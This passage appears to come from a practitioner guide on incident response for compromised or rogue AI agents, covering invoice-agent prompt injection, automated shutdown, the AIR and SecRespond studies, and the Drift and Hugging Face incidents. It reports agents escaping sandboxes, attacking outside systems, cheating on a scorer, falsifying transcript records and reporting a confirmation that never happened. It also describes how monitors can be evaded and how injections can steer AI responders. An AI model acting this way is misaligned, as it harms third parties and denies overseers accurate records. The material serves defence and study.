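A control that blocks the original email may still miss variations of it, so the team should also try moving the instruction into an attachment, splitting it between two emails, or asking for something other than a new account. Matsuoka recommends testing against an attacker who knows how the defences work, and continuing the tests as the agent restarts, condenses its memory, is restored from backup and synchronises with other agents. Matsuoka also separates four results that are easy to confuse: the model recognises the attack, the model refuses it, an outside control blocks the action, or the system recovers without loss. Only the last two are dependable when the model or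 its context may be compromised, so the team shouldn't count a refusal as a pass.

#### Accepting the remaining risk

The record of the decision to resume should name the person who made it. CoSAI recommends leadership approval at the key stages of recovery, and the October guidance reserves the decision to resume for senior leaders. At the invoice company, the finance director should make that decision rather than the head of accounts payable, who is responsible for the backlog.

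A useful record fits on a page. It would state that an email can still influence which supplier the agent pays and how much, that purchasing staff could be tricked into entering a false account, what the company has done about each, and when the director will review the decision. The director should also review it whenever the provider changes the model.

### Recovery during model training

Practice 7 separately recommends what National Law Review's summary calls "training-safe recovery" for incidents during model training. The recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. The summary does not give a procedure for achieving this.

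The first aim matters because reinforcement learning grades a model's attempts at tasks and makes the highly graded behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent breaks out of its sandbox, finds the answers to its task and gets full marks. If the developer fixes the sandbox but keeps training on the same data, training will still reward the break-in. The developer has to exclude the affected trajectories and, if the model has already learned from them, return to an earlier checkpoint.

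For example, a developer saves a checkpoint every 50 training steps. The break-in happens at step 640, and the developer notices at step 700. Going back to step 600 loses 100 steps of training. If a search of older trajectories then finds a similar attempt at step 580, the developer has to go back to step 550. The discarded checkpoints remain useful as evidence.

The second aim rules out training the model with a penalty whenever a monitor raises an alarm. Such training would reward the model equally for behaving better and for behaving the same way without triggering the monitor, for instance by leaving its plans out of its written reasoning. The developer would see fewer alarms in either case and couldn't tell which had happened. Keeping at least one monitor entirely out of training provides an independent check.

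CoSAI's framework recommends using material from incidents in later training. This can make a model more resistant to known injections, but it conflicts with the second aim if the examples include the monitor's verdicts. A developer who follows both documents should train on the attack and the correct response, and leave out anything that reveals how the monitor recognised the misbehaviour.

Companies that rent a model can mostly ignore this, unless they fine-tune it on their own agents' logs. If the invoice company did so, it would need to remove `run-08917` from the training data, because that run ends with the agent reporting a confirmation that never happened.

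### Returning the invoice agent to service

The invoice agent never stopped running, and it can continue under the restrictions of 3 November while the team prepares the rebuilt version. The company therefore does not need to rush the replacement to meet OWASP's eight-hour target.

Before the rebuilt version runs at all, the incident commander confirms that:

1. The new memory store contains no bank details, and every remaining note has a known source.
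2. The harness, instructions, permission rules and tool descriptions match the hashes of the approved versions.
3. The agent has four new credentials, and each system refuses the old ones.
4. Every scheduled job and mailbox rule has an owner.
5. Someone other than the engineer who did the work has checked it.

The team then returns the agent's permissions in stages. Matsuoka recommends returning network and messaging access step by step, and only after issuing new credentials, checking the permission rules and testing with canaries. In conventional recovery, a restored system similarly runs under extra logging before it goes into full production. The thresholds below are suggestions for this agent, and another company would choose its own.

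| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated copy | Process recorded and test emails, with no access to live systems | The controls refuse every false request, the alerts arrive, and an engineer can stop all runs within a minute |
| 2. Live input only | Read real emails and supplier records, but send payment requests to a test system | 30,000 runs with no unexplained difference from the restricted version's payments |
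| 3. Limited payments | Prepare up to 1,000 real payments a day, only to accounts that haven't changed for 90 days | Five daily transfers in which every payment matches an invoice and the supplier database |
| 4. All payments | Work at full volume, with an extra day's wait for changed accounts | Two weeks in which the controls refuse a false test invoice every morning |
| 5. Memory | Save notes about suppliers, but no bank details | No further stage; the finance director reviews the risk after three months |

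Stage 2 needs 30,000 runs because fewer could not rule out differences in more than 0.01% of ordinary runs. The same reasoning applies to the test of a monitor's false-alarm rate. Even 30,000 matching runs provide no such assurance about attacks, because those runs may not include any. Stage 4 therefore includes false invoices, and the team should change their wording and format from day to day.

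Two permissions never come back: the agent can't mark an account as confirmed, and it can't choose the account for a payment.

The team also decides in advance which events would send the agent back a stage: a payment sent to an account that isn't in the supplier database, a test invoice that produces no alert, or a memory entry that nobody can trace to a run. Someone should still investigate a refused payment request, but it is not a good trigger because it shows that the control worked.

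## Automating the response

On 3 November, the analyst opened the alert about the false payment within two minutes. By then the run that had prepared the payment had ended, and the invoice agent had made about 270 more tool calls. The payment was still in the queue, but an agent whose actions take effect immediately needs an automatic stop.

Attackers also act quickly. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security vendor Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

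Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than detecting a problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitor detected this about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. An agent making one call every three seconds would make 3,000 calls in two and a half hours.

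OpenAI also found a flaw in how it interpreted some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI took this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside service. Software that applied the same rule would have dismissed the same alerts, only faster.

Some incidents leave people plenty of time to respond. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with its newer monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the original incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point.

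### CISA's guidance on faster containment

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November and reported by Eddy in early December, concerns attackers' agents, not an organisation's own. It deals with tools such as ARTEX that use agents to automate parts of an intrusion. These tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they let attackers work faster and against more targets. The FBI promoted its own six-step approach on 1 December, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). For an organisation's own agents, the relevant document is still the October key practices, described as practices for rogue agents in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

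Parts of the December guidance are useful for both. CISA wants organisations to approve and test containment actions in advance and to designate people who may carry them out. It also wants them to rehearse for stolen identities, abused API permissions and leaked credentials, any of which could affect the invoice agent. Having approved actions and designated people in place shortens the decision but leaves it to a person, much like the invoice company's one-page policy.

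### AIR: a response inside the agent's loop

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent respond to its own incidents. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, and each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, what counts as an incident and the remedy.

In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the computer's user accounts, into an unprotected working folder. AIR then goes through these steps:

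1. **Check.** The agent has just used its Python tool, so AIR selects the rules for that tool. One asks whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. The agent inspects the folder and its recent context, and finds the copy.
2. **Containment.** The agent deletes the copy.
3. **Recovery.** The agent confirms that no other sensitive files remain exposed in the folder. AIR then has it end the original task.
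4. **Eradication.** The agent writes a new rule, called a guardrail, against plans to copy files from system directories into user folders. In later runs, AIR compares each plan with the guardrail and blocks a matching action before the tool runs.

The check runs after the action, so it can't prevent the first copy. That may be acceptable for a file in a local folder, but not for an email containing confidential data.

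Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. The table totals their results by category and counts a task as an incident only if the agent did something unsafe.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Guardrail prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that allowed a remedy | 535 (94%) |
| Agent in a simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
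| Browser agent | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The coding agent's perfect score for remedies covers only about a fifth of its incidents. Xiao and colleagues classed the rest as irreversible, including cases where the agent had deleted sensitive files or posted them online.

AIR's checks took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and its remedies another 11 to 26 seconds, which is faster than any analyst could respond. On harmless tasks, AIR made the home agent 44% slower and the browser agent 40% slower. It raised no false alarms in 85 such tasks, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, which would mean 700 false alarms a day for the invoice agent. Xiao and colleagues report no false-alarm test for the coding agent.

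When the browser agent had to work out its own remedy instead of following a prescribed one, the success rate fell by 21 percentage points to 77%. Rules written by a language model worked fairly well, but some prescribed impossible remedies, such as "restore deleted file".

The guardrails were good at preventing repeat incidents. Over three rounds of the same 100 tasks, the coding agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many legitimate actions the accumulated guardrails blocked.

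#### When the agent itself is compromised

Xiao and colleagues did not test AIR against an attacker who was trying to defeat it. The agent decides whether an incident has happened and carries out the remedy, using the same model and some of the same context that led to the incident. Suppose the invoice agent had a rule against saving unconfirmed bank accounts. Because it had already read the hidden instruction to record the new account as confirmed, it might well have concluded that nothing was wrong. An attacker who knew about the rule could add another instruction to mislead the check.

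The browser tests included phishing emails and misleading text, and AIR detected 11 of the 12 incidents in the "induced text" category. But the tasks come from a benchmark older than AIR, so nobody could have designed them to get past AIR's checks.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and suggest passing cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence. That won't help if the attacker has made the agent confident. It would be safer to keep AIR's sequence of steps but have a separate monitor run the check and the harness carry out the containment. The invoice agent's destination rule already works without relying on the model's judgement.

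AIR's remedies can also destroy evidence. In the phishing example, the agent deletes the email from the inbox. The invoice company's analyst preserved the evidence by moving the malicious email to a restricted folder.

### SecRespond: AI agents as responders

A separate AI agent could also investigate the incident. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, tested 23 language models in this role, though the compromised systems were ordinary cloud servers rather than AI agents. They attacked ten servers over real network connections, then gave each model a read-only copy of the disk and the alerts from a security product. By design, only 30–40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts. The model had to find the rest on the disk, report what had happened and write a repair plan.

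Wang and colleagues divided the work into 280 checkpoints, each linked to one or more of 52 capability items, such as finding a scheduled task that the attacker had left behind. A checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection and two for planning the remedy. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
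| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Every model was better at detection than at planning, and none found and fixed everything on any server. The plans usually started well, for instance by stopping a malicious process, but left out steps such as replacing leaked credentials or checking that the normal service still worked. In the invoice case, this would be like deleting the malicious email but leaving the false account number in memory.

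The models also tended to follow the alerts instead of searching the whole disk. On average they scored 75% for detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 59% for detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access after a restart.

Wang and colleagues gave some models a general written routine based on the work of experienced responders, and it helped considerably. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. But on another server, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 percentage points, probably because the model stopped looking once it had covered the categories in the routine.

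Claude Opus 4.7 was scored on only nine of the ten servers because it refused every attempt at the tenth, which involved a self-spreading software package. The SANS Institute warned about this problem, and a team could easily discover it during an incident.

Three language models graded the reports, and their scores agreed closely with a human expert's on a sample of checkpoints. The bigger limitation for agent incidents is that the servers had no agent memory or delegation chain to investigate. The tested models also only wrote plans, so the scores don't measure how much damage an AI responder might do if allowed to carry them out. For now, the results support letting an AI responder draft the investigation while a person completes the plan and decides what to do. Newer models will probably score higher, since most model families improved from one version to the next.

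### What software may do without a person

An organisation can give its automatic response different amounts of authority. The last column suggests when each would suit the invoice agent.

| Design | Delay before it takes effect | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Until a person decides; the agent starts about 830 runs an hour | The reviewer's time | An injection alert on a run that changed nothing |
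| Automatic pause, human release | Almost none, if the harness or payment system enforces it | One run or payment waits | A payment to an account that isn't in the supplier database |
| Automatic revocation | Until every service refuses the token, which can take an hour | Everything that uses the credential fails until someone issues a new one | Use of the canary password, or the payment token on an unfamiliar server |
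| Automatic full shutdown | Until all runs stop; queued payments need a separate hold | About 830 invoices an hour pile up | Tampering with the monitors, or harmful actions in many runs at once |

For most alerts, the best default is to pause automatically and have a human lift the pause, because a mistaken pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. Software should be able to hold a payment but not release one, so that an attacker who deceives it can delay a payment but can't get money out.

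The person on call also needs a deadline. If nobody has cleared a serious alert after, say, 30 minutes, the software can move to the next design in the table. Without a deadline, the agent can continue for as long as the alert goes unanswered.

A column in SC Media argues that companies should see evidence that shutdown and revocation work before they give an agent more autonomy. They could apply the same standard to the automatic response. For the first month, it would only record what it would have stopped, and the team would compare that record with the analysts' decisions.

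### What OpenAI has promised and built

OpenAI announced its plans for automated shutdown in August, after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the relevant part of OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was working towards tiered responses to misaligned behaviour, and its end goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. In the meantime, alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In a letter to two members of Congress on 2 September, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, OpenAI said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities".

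The 30-minute rule was sensible because it called for a pause when an alert went unresolved, but it relied on people to apply it. If they had done so on 20 September, the run would have stopped in under an hour instead of two and a half hours. Mediafax reports that the delay led OpenAI to revise its procedures.

OpenAI has since deployed a system called Control Room across its research infrastructure, as described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before the model produces a response. A model that monitors the training of frontier models can signal Control Room to stop a task. The model being run stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This delay occurs because the software reuses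 recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate the delay.

OpenAI has built automatic stopping for its own research, although the 35-second figure comes from the company. An agent that makes a call every three seconds could still make about a dozen calls in that time, and its tokens would stay valid. The Insider describes a system for research tasks, so a company whose agent uses an OpenAI model still needs its own controls.

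### The cost of a false stop and a late one

Suppose the invoice agent's destination rule fires at 16:30. The payment queue goes to the bank at 17:00, and the person on call needs an hour to decide. The company makes these assumptions:

- The payment is for $8,000 and the bank recovers half of such money on average, so a late stop costs $4,000 if the alert is real.
- 5% of the destination rule's alerts are real, as in the earlier estimate.
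- A payment that misses the transfer goes out a day late, which costs an average of $1 in supplier queries and late fees.

Waiting for the person costs an average of $200 per alert (0.05 × $4,000). Automatically holding the one suspicious payment costs $1, so the software should do it. Stopping the agent and holding the whole queue would delay about 20,000 payments and cost $20,000, which is more than the expected loss of $4,000 even if the alert is certainly real.

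If holding all payments costs $20,000 and there is a 5% chance that the attack is real, the hold makes sense only if the attack would cost more than $400,000 ($20,000 ÷ 0.05). The company should therefore hold all payments only when there are signs that many are at risk.

Automatically holding one payment is cheaper than waiting for a person to decide unless a late payment costs more than $200, so the case for it doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If the alert comes in the morning, the person has hours to decide and the hold saves much less, but it is still cheap enough to leave on all day. Confidential files sent by an agent don't wait in a queue as payments do, so stopping the agent late is harmful at any hour.

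### Attacks on the automatic response

An attacker can also trigger shutdowns on purpose. If every injection alert shut down the invoice agent for an hour-long review, the attacker could keep it out of service by sending one obvious injection an hour. A daily limit on automatic shutdowns would not solve this, because the attacker could use up the limit before the real attack.

An automated response is safer when it is as narrow as the evidence allows. An alert about an injection in an email should pause only the run that read that email. A full shutdown should depend on signals that an outsider can't easily produce, such as a change to the monitor's settings.

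A response system can also stop the agent when the system itself fails. Control Room blocks all model requests if it breaks down or an attacker interferes with it, and keeps blocking them until it recovers. OpenAI already applies this to frontier research and plans to extend it to the rest. If the invoice company's response system failed, the company would only hold payments, as it would if its destination rule crashed.

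An AI responder creates a further risk because, like any AI tool that reads logs, it may follow instructions hidden in them. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM agents security duality* that agents used for security become targets themselves.

The malicious email could include a second hidden sentence saying that the security team had already cleared the alert, which would protect the attack, or telling the responder to revoke every credential connected to the supplier, which would cause an outage. A successful injection makes a monitor give a wrong verdict, but it can make a responder with administrator permissions carry out the attacker's instruction.

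The company can reduce this risk by separating the model that reads the logs from the program that acts. The model may only choose an action from a short list, such as "hold payment" or "block memory entry", and supply a record number. A simple program then confirms that the record belongs to the affected run before it acts. Only a person may delete evidence, release payments or close serious alerts.

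Someone should also review each new guardrail before it takes effect beyond the original run. AIR's agent writes guardrails for later runs from the details of an incident, which may include the attacker's words. An attacker might provoke a minor incident to produce a guardrail that blocks payments to a genuine supplier.

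## How the response went in two real incidents

Real responders have had less to work with than the invoice agent's team, which had complete logs and a queue that held payments until 17:00. Two incidents have enough dates on record to time the response. The first was an attack in August 2025, the theft of access tokens from the Drift chat agent. In the second, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to.

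### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, hosted it, and the companies connected it to other services, most often Salesforce, where many businesses keep sales and support records. Each connection gave Drift an OAuth token for the company's data. The attackers stole these tokens and used them directly, so they did not need to trick Drift's model.

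Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported on 26 August 2025 that the theft of data from Salesforce customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue in Drift that day. On the same day, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace.

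The intruders had been inside Salesloft for much longer. The security firm Mandiant investigated for Salesloft and found that the intruders had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there. Salesloft gave no date for the token theft, but at least four and a half months passed between the first intrusion and the announcement.

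The breach was also wider than Salesloft first thought. It had told customers that only those with a Salesforce connection were affected, but on 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The mass revocation on 20 August had covered only the Salesforce connection, and customers waited about another week for advice to replace their other tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

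Google identified more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Revoking the tokens stopped new queries, but the attackers had already copied data and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Each customer so had to find out which of its records the attackers had copied, look for secrets in them, replace those secrets and check whether anyone had used them. The attackers had deleted their query jobs, but Google found that the underlying logs were intact.

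Much of this work fell to customers such as Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Cloudflare then found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support records and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse. Salesloft could not have done this for Cloudflare, just as ConnectWise could not check every customer's environment a year later.

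### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws with a test called ExploitGym. The agents ran in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. They escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had done it.

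Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

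#### The alerts before the attack

OpenAI's technical report describes several signals that its staff saw before the agents reached Hugging Face. The message board was on an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes none |
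| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a scan of the internal network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package server has failed, and monitoring raises an alert | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the server, take it offline and rebuild it |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual calls connected to the server's accounts | Responders start stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

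The technical response on 5 July followed the usual advice. The team preserved the server's storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. It blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer. The tests resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the public internet again. They had a new message board later that day. The team had fixed the flaw, but the agents still had the same kind of task and shared a server. Some of them came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed. The team might have found the problem before the tests resumed if it had tried the new controls against agents looking for another way out.

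Responders found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it or did not grasp its significance. The information had not reached the people who needed it. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several such signs. "Failed to act" is the better description of what happened on 27 June, because responders had seen the board.

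Outside practitioners were harsher. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by the research firm IANS, faculty member Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not make sure it would detect further attacks on a server it knew the agents were targeting. Williams was writing with hindsight, and negligence is for a court to decide, but his criticism of the monitoring is hard to answer because the agents had internet access for more than 11 days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

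The on-call staff also had no agreed definition of an incident that covered the activity. Under the later October guidance, the activity of 27 June would have counted as at least a near-miss. OpenAI has since begun writing severity levels that define which agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause or end a run.

#### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system flagged the compromise by correlating several signals. The company then closed the routes the agents had used to get in, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens.

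The disclosure makes detection sound smoother than it was. On a readiness page for security teams, SANS says alerts fired over a weekend at the wrong severity, so nobody on call was paged. The page draws on a debrief by the responders of an unnamed company, almost certainly Hugging Face. It describes an autonomous attack in July 2026, after which the company rebuilt a third of its environment, and refers readers to a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says its post-mortem draws on a session on 23 July, at which Hugging Face's response team gave a first-hand account to nearly 700 security chiefs. Hugging Face's own list of improvements also matches the SANS account, since it includes paging someone within minutes on any day of the week.

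Someone at the debrief asked whether the response had been "just the standard playbook, faster", and the answer, in SANS's summary, was "mostly yes". SANS has an interest in that answer because it sells courses in incident response, but almost every step on Hugging Face's list would also belong in a plan for an ordinary intrusion. The responders also said they should have had decoys such as canaries in place.

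Hugging Face first gave the more than 17,000 recorded events to commercial models, but their safety controls blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. But SANS reports that the team had not checked the model for hidden behaviour beforehand.

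The agents had left benchmark code across the systems, and responders could not tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's access. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, writes in a SANS article that Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. He prefers this to reconstructing every step of the attack. Rebuilding was probably the right choice for a company that could do it quickly, provided that someone copied the machines first.

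#### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but that attack was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered its role in the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating that separate attack.

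Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool, and had created an administrator account on the package server. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next day, about eight hours after the agents created it. Pausing the runs at the first alert would have prevented most of this, and if the alert had been false, the pause would only have delayed a test.

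On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. If the companies had compared technical details when they spoke on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

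OpenAI then shut the agents down in stages:

- **20 July:** Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and blocked ExploitGym from running at all.
- **23 July:** Staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models behind most of the attack, and had locked the models' weights.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it.
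- **29 July:** Staff shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, a low-traffic one that they had identified after the first shutdown.

The pause later extended beyond these models. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, according to SC Media. Keeping model versions in the agent inventory helps when staff need to shut down a specific checkpoint, as they did on 29 July.

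#### What the evidence could establish

Hugging Face could see what the agents did but had to infer why. It reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to the extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its inference from these actions that the agents wanted to cheat on the test and expected Hugging Face to hold the solutions.

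Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers. This difference in motive would not have changed the containment, but it affects prevention, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that is looking for information about the scorer.

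The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but only six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the data and say these agents were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified some of the record so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale.

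OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, so the receiving systems' records are still the safer evidence.

It is also unclear whether the agents took user data. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and said it was still assessing whether customer data was affected. Lee later wrote that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken. But OpenAI's report describes agents downloading a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file belonged to a cybersecurity benchmark, so Hugging Face may not have counted it as user data.

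No outsider has confirmed the times in OpenAI's account of its response. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the response, and Redwood's publication is a copy of the same joint report. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser.

### The responses compared

The July incident has two columns because Hugging Face and OpenAI each had to detect and contain it. "Not established" marks an interval whose start or end is uncertain.

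| | Salesloft Drift | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | Salesloft, by its own account | Monitoring that used a language model to sort alerts | An internal team in May; a monitoring tool on 27 June and 19 July |
| Time to detect | 12 days from the first known data theft; time from the token theft not established | Not established; under three days from entry | 11.5 days from renewed internet access to the alert of 19 July; about nine days from the entry into Hugging Face to the discovery of the link |
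| Time to contain | Same day for Salesforce tokens; 16 more days until Drift was offline | Not established from detection; about two and a half days from entry | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert to the first stops; time to full containment not established |
| Means of containment | Revoking tokens, then taking the product offline | Removing access, replacing credentials, rebuilding machines | Stopping runs, removing accounts, cutting network access, locking model weights |
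| Missing evidence | Date of the token theft; what the attackers copied from each customer, until the customer checked | The agents' reasoning and, at first, who ran them | Some messages and activity; parts of some transcripts were false |
| Changes made | Replaced credentials and separated Drift's systems from Salesloft's | Faster paging and stricter controls on its clusters | Wider monitoring, tools to stop tests by type, and rules for escalation |

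Some writers, including Lee, say the attack lasted four days, counting from 9 July, when the agents were active in an outside sandbox. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, says the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July and had access until 13 July.

OpenAI's detection time depends even more on the starting point. It began stopping the runs less than six hours after the alert of 19 July, but 22 days after the alert of 27 June, when responders first linked the message board to the test. A company that reports only the time from the final alert will leave out its most serious delay.

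In both incidents, the responders could act within hours once they decided to. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI rebuilt a server in an evening. They took far longer to recognise what they were dealing with, and then to find the connections and copies they had missed. Faster revocation would have helped the Drift customers little if nobody had noticed the theft for 12 days.

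### How far the two cases apply to other agents

OpenAI's test was unlike most companies' use of agents. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and its agents had reduced safeguards and a very long time to work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness it uses in its products could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made that measurement itself, and it applies only to this test.

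The failures in the response are less unusual. With the invoice agent, too, a weekend alert could page nobody, a responder could decide to let a run continue, or a restart could leave part of the cause in place. Even without any special ability, the agent could do harm until someone stopped it.

The Drift incident is closer to an ordinary deployment, because many companies give a vendor's agent standing access to their data. It is good evidence that a customer needs its own logs and a list of the secrets in its records. But it provides little evidence about agents that act on what they read, because the attackers never used the agent to carry out their instructions.

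Neither case involved a prompt injection from an outsider or a poisoned memory that steered a company's agent. So they don't test the steps that mattered most in the invoice incident, such as finding every run that read a false note.

Two incidents are also too few to show a typical detection time, and both became known because they were large and reached other organisations. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and others from the same summer, and one of Anthropic's incidents had gone undetected for months. Incidents that companies never notice, or that they contain quietly, don't appear in such lists.

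## Notifying those affected and the authorities

After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare could not start replacing its exposed tokens until Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the breach. Some repairs can only be made by the people whose systems were affected, so late notice prolongs the harm even after responders have stopped the agent.

### Affected parties, government and the public

According to the National Law Review, key practice 8 of the October guidance calls for operators to notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents kept stolen credentials on an outside storage service. Such a service may hold evidence nobody else has, and the agents may have left accounts or files there.

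Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected party's responders. To start searching their logs, they need the times in UTC, the addresses and accounts the agent used, the commands it ran, anything it left behind and the name of someone to call. A transcript also shows the agent's failed attempts, which the victim's logs may not record. But it can contain another victim's passwords, so the operator should send each party only the part about its own systems.

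Under Practice 9, operators first meet their legal duties, including any reports to CISA and law enforcement. They can then voluntarily tell NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them, not just on which systems were compromised.

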